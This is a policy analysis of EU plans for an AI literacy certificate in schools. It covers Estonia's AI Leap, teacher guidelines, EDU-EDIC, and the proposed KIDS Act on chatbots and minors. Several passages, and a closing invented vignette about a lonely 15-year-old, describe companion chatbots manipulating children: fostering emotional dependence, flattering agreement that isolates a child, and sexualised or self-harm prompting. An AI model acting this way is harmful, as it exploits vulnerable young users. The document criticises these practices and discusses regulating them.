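Estonia has shown that a country can start a large AI programme quickly. In February 2025, President Alar Karis announced AI Leap (*TI-Hüpe*), named after the Tiger Leap programme that brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the 1990s. AI Leap began that September. The plan for the first year covered about 20,000 students in years 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers, and vocational schools were to join later.

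The state and private backers run the programme together through a foundation. OpenAI was the first technology partner, with a version of ChatGPT for education. Teachers receive training and meet to exchange methods, because the programme aims to change how students learn with AI as well as provide accounts.

The clearest result of Estonia's programme so far is its speed. It launched about six months after it was announced, less time than the Commission has for its pilot. But Estonia had one government, about 1.4 million inhabitants and no common test to write. The programme's students are also mostly 16 or older, so they would earn the certificate just before starting the programme rather than at the end of it.

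It is harder to tell whether AI Leap helps Estonian students learn more, because whole year groups joined at once, leaving few similar students outside the programme to compare them with. Estonia's excellent PISA 2025 results can't be due to AI Leap, because students took that test before the programme started. Researchers at the University of Tartu and Stanford University are studying the effects together with OpenAI, which also supplies the tool.

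### Guidelines and advice for schools

On 5 March 2026, the Commission published four sets of guidelines for primary and secondary teachers, described in Creatives Unite's *Brussels arms teachers against AI threats and online disinformation* (2026):

- **AI and data.** This update of a 2022 text is for teachers with little experience of AI. It explains the legal and ethical questions and gives classroom examples.
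- **Disinformation and digital literacy.** The new edition covers generative AI and influencers, and includes lesson plans and a glossary.
- **Digital teaching materials.** Teachers get criteria for finding, choosing and making reliable materials.
- **Informatics.** The methods go beyond coding and suit both specialists and beginners.

The disinformation lessons are the most immediately useful for the certificate because teachers can try them before the learning outcomes exist. The AI guidelines help more with choosing tools. According to Digital Watch, the Commission points out in them that general-purpose chatbots were not designed for schools and may lack suitable safeguards. It also lists questions schools should ask about privacy, human oversight and fairness.

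All four are voluntary reading, and teachers who read them get no feedback on their lessons. The planned EU Network of Advisory and Support Services could fill some of that gap. According to The Brussels Times, it will start in 2027, connect national and regional services, and help schools with leadership, wellbeing, digital and AI readiness, and cooperation with parents. Erasmus+ will also help launch 30 regional services.

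Thirty services are few for the EU, which divides its territory into more than 240 regions for its main regional funding. If each service covered one region, about seven in eight regions would have none. AI is also only part of one item on the services' list of tasks. The services could still be valuable for the pilot if the Commission chose schools near them, but a new service that starts in autumn 2027 would be learning its job at the same time as the teachers it advises.

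### The EDU-EDIC consortium

The package's European Digital Infrastructure Consortium for education (EDU-EDIC) has its seat in The Hague, and its members are Belgium, Croatia, Finland, France, Greece, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Spain, according to the European Commission's *Member States join forces to develop sovereign digital infrastructure on education*.

That article dates the founding decision to 4 November 2026, while The Brussels Times and Chronicle.lu give 3 November. InfoEUROPA's *Decisión Consorcio de Infraestructuras Digitales Europeas para la Educación* (2026) explains that the Commission took the decision on 3 November and published it the next day. The official launch followed on 20 November.

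Under the 2022 EU decision that created this kind of consortium, available on EUR-Lex, each one is a separate legal entity that can own property, sign contracts and go to court. At least three member states have to apply to set one up, and the Commission approves the application. An assembly of the members controls the budget and appoints a director. If the consortium runs into debt, members are normally liable only up to the amount they have contributed, and the EU is not liable for any of it.

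The Commission takes part in the assembly without a vote, and can veto decisions only on activities funded by centrally managed EU programmes. So if Mînzatu wanted EDU-EDIC to build software for the certificate, she would have to persuade its members. Germany and Estonia are not members, but any EU member state may join later if it contributes money or something else of value, or attend as an observer if it doesn't.

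EDU-EDIC works in four areas: shared infrastructure and technical standards, secure exchange of educational data, European AI tools for teaching and learning, and support for education technology companies. In the European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education*, Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for technology, said Europe must be able to rely on trusted and safe systems in a sector as sensitive as education. News.at's *EU-Kommission will KI-Infrastruktur in Schulen ausbauen* (2026) also reports that the Commission wants to secure technical independence.

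A European chatbot with prepared answers for classroom exercises would fit this programme well, but it is unlikely to be ready by September 2027. The EDU-EDIC consortium still has to organise itself. According to the European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)*, the budgets of such consortia depend on members' contributions and any grants they win. An earlier consortium, for digital models of cities, was approved in February 2024 but did not hold its founding until that December. The pilot should use existing software and treat anything from EDU-EDIC as a later improvement.

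### Do the lessons need a chatbot?

Schools can teach much of the certificate's likely content without live AI, because students can look for errors in a chatbot's printed answers. But students need an AI tool to practise asking follow-up questions, as in the French workshop, or dividing up a task.

| Set-up | What students can practise | What the school needs |
|---|---|---|
| Printed chatbot answers | Finding errors, comparing sources, deciding when not to use AI | A photocopier and some books |
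| One chatbot on the classroom screen | Predicting an answer, improving a question together | One computer and the teacher's account |
| Simulated chatbot with prepared replies | Searching for evidence and asking simple follow-up questions | One computer for every two students |
| Live chatbot for each student | Planning, drafting and revising their own work | A computer and account per student, plus data protection arrangements |

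A sensible minimum for the pilot would be printed answers in most lessons and a simulated chatbot in two of them. With 26 laptops and students in pairs, a school could teach two classes of 25 at once. The Commission shouldn't require individual accounts, which create most of the legal work and add little to a lesson on checking facts.

Phone bans are not a major obstacle either, because students can use school computers for these exercises. The European School Education Platform's *Exploring the impact of mobile phone bans in schools* notes that more countries are restricting phones in schools. Phones would be a poor choice anyway, since comparing three texts on a small screen is hard and some students don't own a good phone.

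A school that bans chatbots could still take part if the certificate tested only judgement. It could use the printed answers and the simulation, neither of which lets students hand their homework to AI. If the test also covered working with a live chatbot, the ban would put the school's students at a disadvantage. The Commission should decide whether to test live chatbot use before it recruits schools, because some will join only if they can keep their ban.

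Disadvantaged students may lack a device or reliable internet at home, according to the European Commission, so practice that counts towards the certificate should be done in school, not as homework.

### Eight lessons and what they replace

Existing courses vary widely in length. French students spend 60 to 90 minutes on each pair of Pix courses. The French chatbot workshop took two hours, and the American lessons on lateral reading took five. DAILy, a middle-school AI course developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes about 30 hours.

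The certificate would probably take about eight lessons: six for teaching and practice, one for getting used to the test software and one for the test. That is enough time to teach students to check a chatbot's answers, decide what to delegate to it and understand the basics of how it works, but not to cover all 19 competences.

Eight lessons are less than 1% of the year for a student who has 32 lessons a week for 36 weeks. But if all eight came from a history course with two lessons a week, history would lose 11% of its time. A subject with one lesson a week would lose 22%.

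In early 2026, Austria's education minister, Christoph Wiederkehr, proposed cutting Latin in academic secondary schools to make room for AI and media education, and Latin teachers objected. The Commission would be asking 27 countries to make room for only eight lessons, so the dispute in each would be smaller.

Schools can reduce the loss of subject teaching time by using AI lessons to teach the subject as well. Students who correct a chatbot's account of the Berlin Wall, for example, also learn about 1989. Two lessons each in history, science, computing and the national language would spread the burden, but four teachers would then need training instead of one. Using one teacher is easier to organise for the pilot, and holding the lessons in a project week would avoid rewriting the timetable.

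Teachers also need time outside class, which is easier to overlook. A teacher who spends an hour preparing each of the eight lessons and ten minutes marking each of 25 tests needs about 12 hours on top of the lessons and the day of training. Ready-made materials would save several of those hours. Without them or time off from other duties, the schools most likely to volunteer are those where teachers already have time to spare.

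Students who read poorly should not lose reading lessons to the certificate, but a school could teach both together by using a short chatbot answer as the reading text.

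## Should the EU teach children about AI or regulate the products they use?

When Mînzatu presented the certificate on 5 November, she had to explain why the EU would promote AI in schools while trying to keep young teenagers off social media. The two policies fit together fairly well, because lessons and product rules deal with different problems. Lessons are the better answer to false information, since no law can remove it completely. For chatbots that make children emotionally dependent, product rules are better, because companies control the design and nobody has shown that lessons protect children from such dependence.

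### Tutors, companions and chatbots

Naharnet reported that Mînzatu distinguished AI tutoring from addictive platform algorithms. The distinction holds for a maths program that sets ten exercises and then stops, but it is less convincing for other AI that teenagers use, because some of it is part of a platform. Snapchat, for example, has a built-in chatbot called My AI.

AI companions such as Character.AI and Replika are even further from her example. In *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) warn that some companions have drawn children into sexualised conversations or prompted them to harm themselves.

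In June 2026, YouGov surveyed 970 French children and teenagers aged 11 to 17 for the think tank interface. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, reports that 59% of those who used AI companions spent more time on them than they would like. The share was 57% for AI built into social media and 45% for general chatbots. Galissaire points out that wanting to spend less time on something is not addiction. The survey also can't show whether the products' design is to blame. But 45% is high for the kind of chatbot that students also use for homework.

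Mînzatu separated AI from addictive design more neatly than the Commission does. Seven weeks before she spoke, the Commission had proposed the EU KIDS Act, a law on children's online safety that covers chatbots as well as social media. Under Article 14, companies would have to avoid designs that simulate a relationship in ways likely to make minors emotionally dependent. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that the duties are the same for companions and general chatbots.

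One of these duties could make personalised learning harder, because by default a chatbot could not reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. A student who uses a general chatbot as a tutor might have to explain every week that she struggles with fractions. It is unclear whether a dedicated tutoring program would face the same limit, because the definitions are hard to apply.

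### Where the social media age limit stands

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would set a single age of 15 across the EU for opening one's own account on certain social networks and video platforms. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, describes three age groups:

- **Under 13:** no account, apart from guardian-controlled access to some video services made for young children.
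- **13 and 14:** a "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises, with limits on features, contacts and screen time.
- **15 to 17:** an account without parental permission, on a service that must still meet safety rules for minors.

There is no equivalent ban for chatbots, which children under 13 could use if a parent enabled and controlled their access. The European Parliament had wanted stricter limits. In October 2025, a committee proposed a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions unless parents agree, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. The full Parliament called for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 the following month.

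As of early December 2026, the KIDS Act is still a proposal. The public could comment until 26 November, and the Commission will now summarise the responses for Parliament and the Council (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*). When ministers debated the proposal on 20 November, most supported a minimum age but disagreed about the details (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act*). Germany stressed a limit of 13 and liked the graduated approach, Poland and Denmark wanted a flat limit of 15, and Estonia opposed age limits altogether.

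Some countries are making their own laws rather than waiting for EU rules. Greece's is due to take effect in January 2027. The Commission delayed Austria's until July to avoid an overlap with the KIDS Act.

Adoption could take years, according to *EU chief proposes bloc-wide social media ban for kids under 13* (McNeil and Chan, 2026). The first students may therefore earn the certificate before the Act protects them.

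If the certificate is for 15-year-olds, it would also come too late. Students would take it at about the age when they could open their own accounts, and they should be prepared before then. Some children use chatbots even earlier. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds in the YouGov survey who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

### The Healthy Screens Pledge

The Education and Skills Package includes a softer measure on the same subject, a European Healthy Screens Pledge that the Commission will propose. According to EUbusiness, it would offer families and schools shared advice and tools for staying safe online, managing screen time and balancing it with time offline. The Commission has not explained what signatories would promise. Pledges are normally voluntary, so this one probably won't oblige schools or companies to do anything.

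Parents could use support in guiding their children's use of generative AI. In the YouGov survey, 42% said they received none. Parents also underestimated that use: 26% thought their 11- or 12-year-old used a general AI tool every week, while 40% of children that age said they did. Guidance could prompt some of these parents to ask their children about it. The announcement describes help for schools, parents and pupils but mentions no commitments by the companies that design the products.

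### Whose job is it to keep children safe?

Several critics of the EU's child safety plans have argued that companies should be responsible for children's safety. They were discussing age limits and parental controls, but their argument also applies to the AI literacy certificate.

A chatbot company is better placed than a student to make its product safe. It knows how the product works, can test it on thousands of simulated conversations and can change a setting for every user under 18 overnight, while a 15-year-old sees only her own conversation. The pilot will reach only a small share of Europe's 15-year-olds, and those who most need protection may learn the least from it. If a certified student then falls for a manipulative chatbot, adults may say that she should have known better, and the company can point to the lessons as proof that society has dealt with the problem.

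Mental Health Europe's *Joint Statement* (2026), which more than 140 organisations signed, asks the EU to make platforms legally responsible instead of banning children from social media. Simeon de Brouwer of the digital rights group EDRi told McNeil and Chan that an age limit only delays children's exposure and leaves the business model unchanged. Galissaire wants the companies that design AI systems to remain mainly responsible for reducing risks. In July, a report ordered by the Commission also recommended that companies be required to show that their services are safe for minors, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026).

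The Commission's record gives the critics some support. A year before it announced a certificate for children, it proposed to soften the AI literacy duty on organisations and postpone other duties in the AI Act. The industry's part in writing the AI Literacy Framework also supports the critics' case.

The best argument for teaching children about AI as well as regulating products is that no rule removes every false or manipulative answer. If a chatbot gets one answer in 200 wrong, a student who reads 1,000 answers a year will see about five wrong ones. A law that halved the error rate would still leave two or three. Product rules also barely reach some people who manipulate students, such as a fraudster who uses a freely available model to imitate a student's friend. Students will therefore need to check what they read, whatever law Parliament and the Council could plausibly pass.

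Mînzatu's case for the certificate rests on this view, since students need to "check" AI and "spot manipulation" only if some unreliable output and manipulation still reach them. Estonia's culture minister, Heidy Purga, made a related argument against age limits, telling the other ministers that children are clever enough to get around them and that bans can create a false sense of security. Consistent with that position, her government has brought chatbots into schools through AI Leap.

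I find the reply convincing for facts but not for emotional dependence.

A company decides whether its chatbot messages a child at midnight or tells her that it missed her, and a law can forbid both. The school trials so far tested whether students could write prompts and spot wrong answers in science and maths. They did not test whether students can stop talking to a companion chatbot.

The EU can pass binding rules for companies but not for what schools teach, so a certificate is a weak substitute for regulating AI products.

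### What EU law already does for students

| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | Emotion recognition in schools; manipulation, or exploitation of a person's age, that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, transparency | Chatbots must make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
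| AI Act, high-risk systems | AI for admission, grading and exam monitoring | Applies from 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Students' personal data, at school and at home | Applies since May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act | Minors' privacy and safety on online platforms | Applies since 2024 |
| KIDS Act | Social media accounts, games, chatbots and companions | Proposal |

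Companies may still sell "high-risk" grading software, but they will have to manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and allow a person to oversee it. Schools that use the software will have to assign someone competent to do that. The later date, which Parliament and the Council agreed to in the Digital Omnibus, falls three months into the pilot's school year, so new software that marks a certificate test in March 2028 would have to comply. Older systems are mostly exempt until their makers change them significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

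The AI Act's high-risk category also includes AI that assesses what students have learned in order to steer their learning. A personalised tutor, Mînzatu's example of harmless AI, may therefore face stricter rules than a companion app that only chats.

The ban on emotion recognition covers systems that infer feelings from biometric data, such as faces or voices, so a school may not use cameras to score how bored its students look. The exception for medical or safety reasons is narrow and would probably not cover a general check on students' stress. The ban does not apply at home, and it does not stop a chatbot from guessing that a student is sad from what he types.

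Data protection law does apply there. Eurochild's *Joint Letter EP Digital Omnibus on AI February 2026* (2026) cites the GDPR's requirement of parental consent for children below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. A company that relies on consent therefore needs a parent's approval for a 15-year-old in Germany, where the age is 16, but not in Austria, where it is 14. Schools usually process data on a different legal basis, as part of their public task.

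Galissaire notes that the Commission has already made a preliminary finding against TikTok under the Digital Services Act over infinite scroll, autoplay and other addictive features. But that law's duties apply to platforms, and the KIDS Act would extend similar duties to chatbots and AI companions.

### A lonely 15-year-old

Roeingh describes an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. None of these messages looks harmful on its own. The following case is invented but follows the same pattern.

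Emil is 15 and has just moved to a new school in Vienna. He asks a companion app for help with an essay and mentions that he eats lunch alone. The next day, the app asks how lunch went. After two weeks, it greets him with "I missed you". After two months, he talks to it until one in the morning. When a classmate invites him to a football match, he tells the app that the others don't really understand him. The app agrees, and he stays at home.

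A lesson could teach Emil that the app cannot miss people when they are away and that agreeable answers keep people talking. The AI Literacy Framework includes an activity on such features. He might recognise the pattern in the second week, or a friend from his old school might point it out. But even if he knows all this and can pass a test on manipulation, he may still feel better when he talks to the app and return to it the same day.

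A product rule would act earlier. Under Article 14 of the KIDS Act, the app could not by default bring up yesterday's lunch, and its maker would have to assess the risk of dependence before launch. The maker would find it hard to defend an app that says "I missed you." The rule could still miss the app's tendency to agree with Emil, because this can result from how a company trains its model, which Article 14 does not expressly address. It could also miss harm that builds up over months, especially if the maker is a small company, which would not have to monitor risks after launch. If Emil used his older brother's account, the app might treat him as an adult.

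**An age limit** would do nothing for Emil under the Commission's proposal, because he is old enough for social media and chatbots have no general minimum age. The parliamentary committee's proposed limit of 16 would keep him off companion apps unless his parents agreed, but he could still use a general chatbot, and the limit would stop applying when he turned 16. The limit would help a 12-year-old more, if companies checked ages. Most of these services already exclude under-13s in their terms, yet 16% of the 11- and 12-year-olds in the YouGov survey regularly used AI companions.

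Taking the app away also has a downside if it is the only place where Emil talks about his day. Purga made this point about the internet in general, saying it is the only source of support for some children. Mental Health Europe wants the EU to both regulate platforms and invest in face-to-face support for young people. For Emil, that could be a school counsellor, and a teacher giving the lesson on companions could tell the class where to find her.
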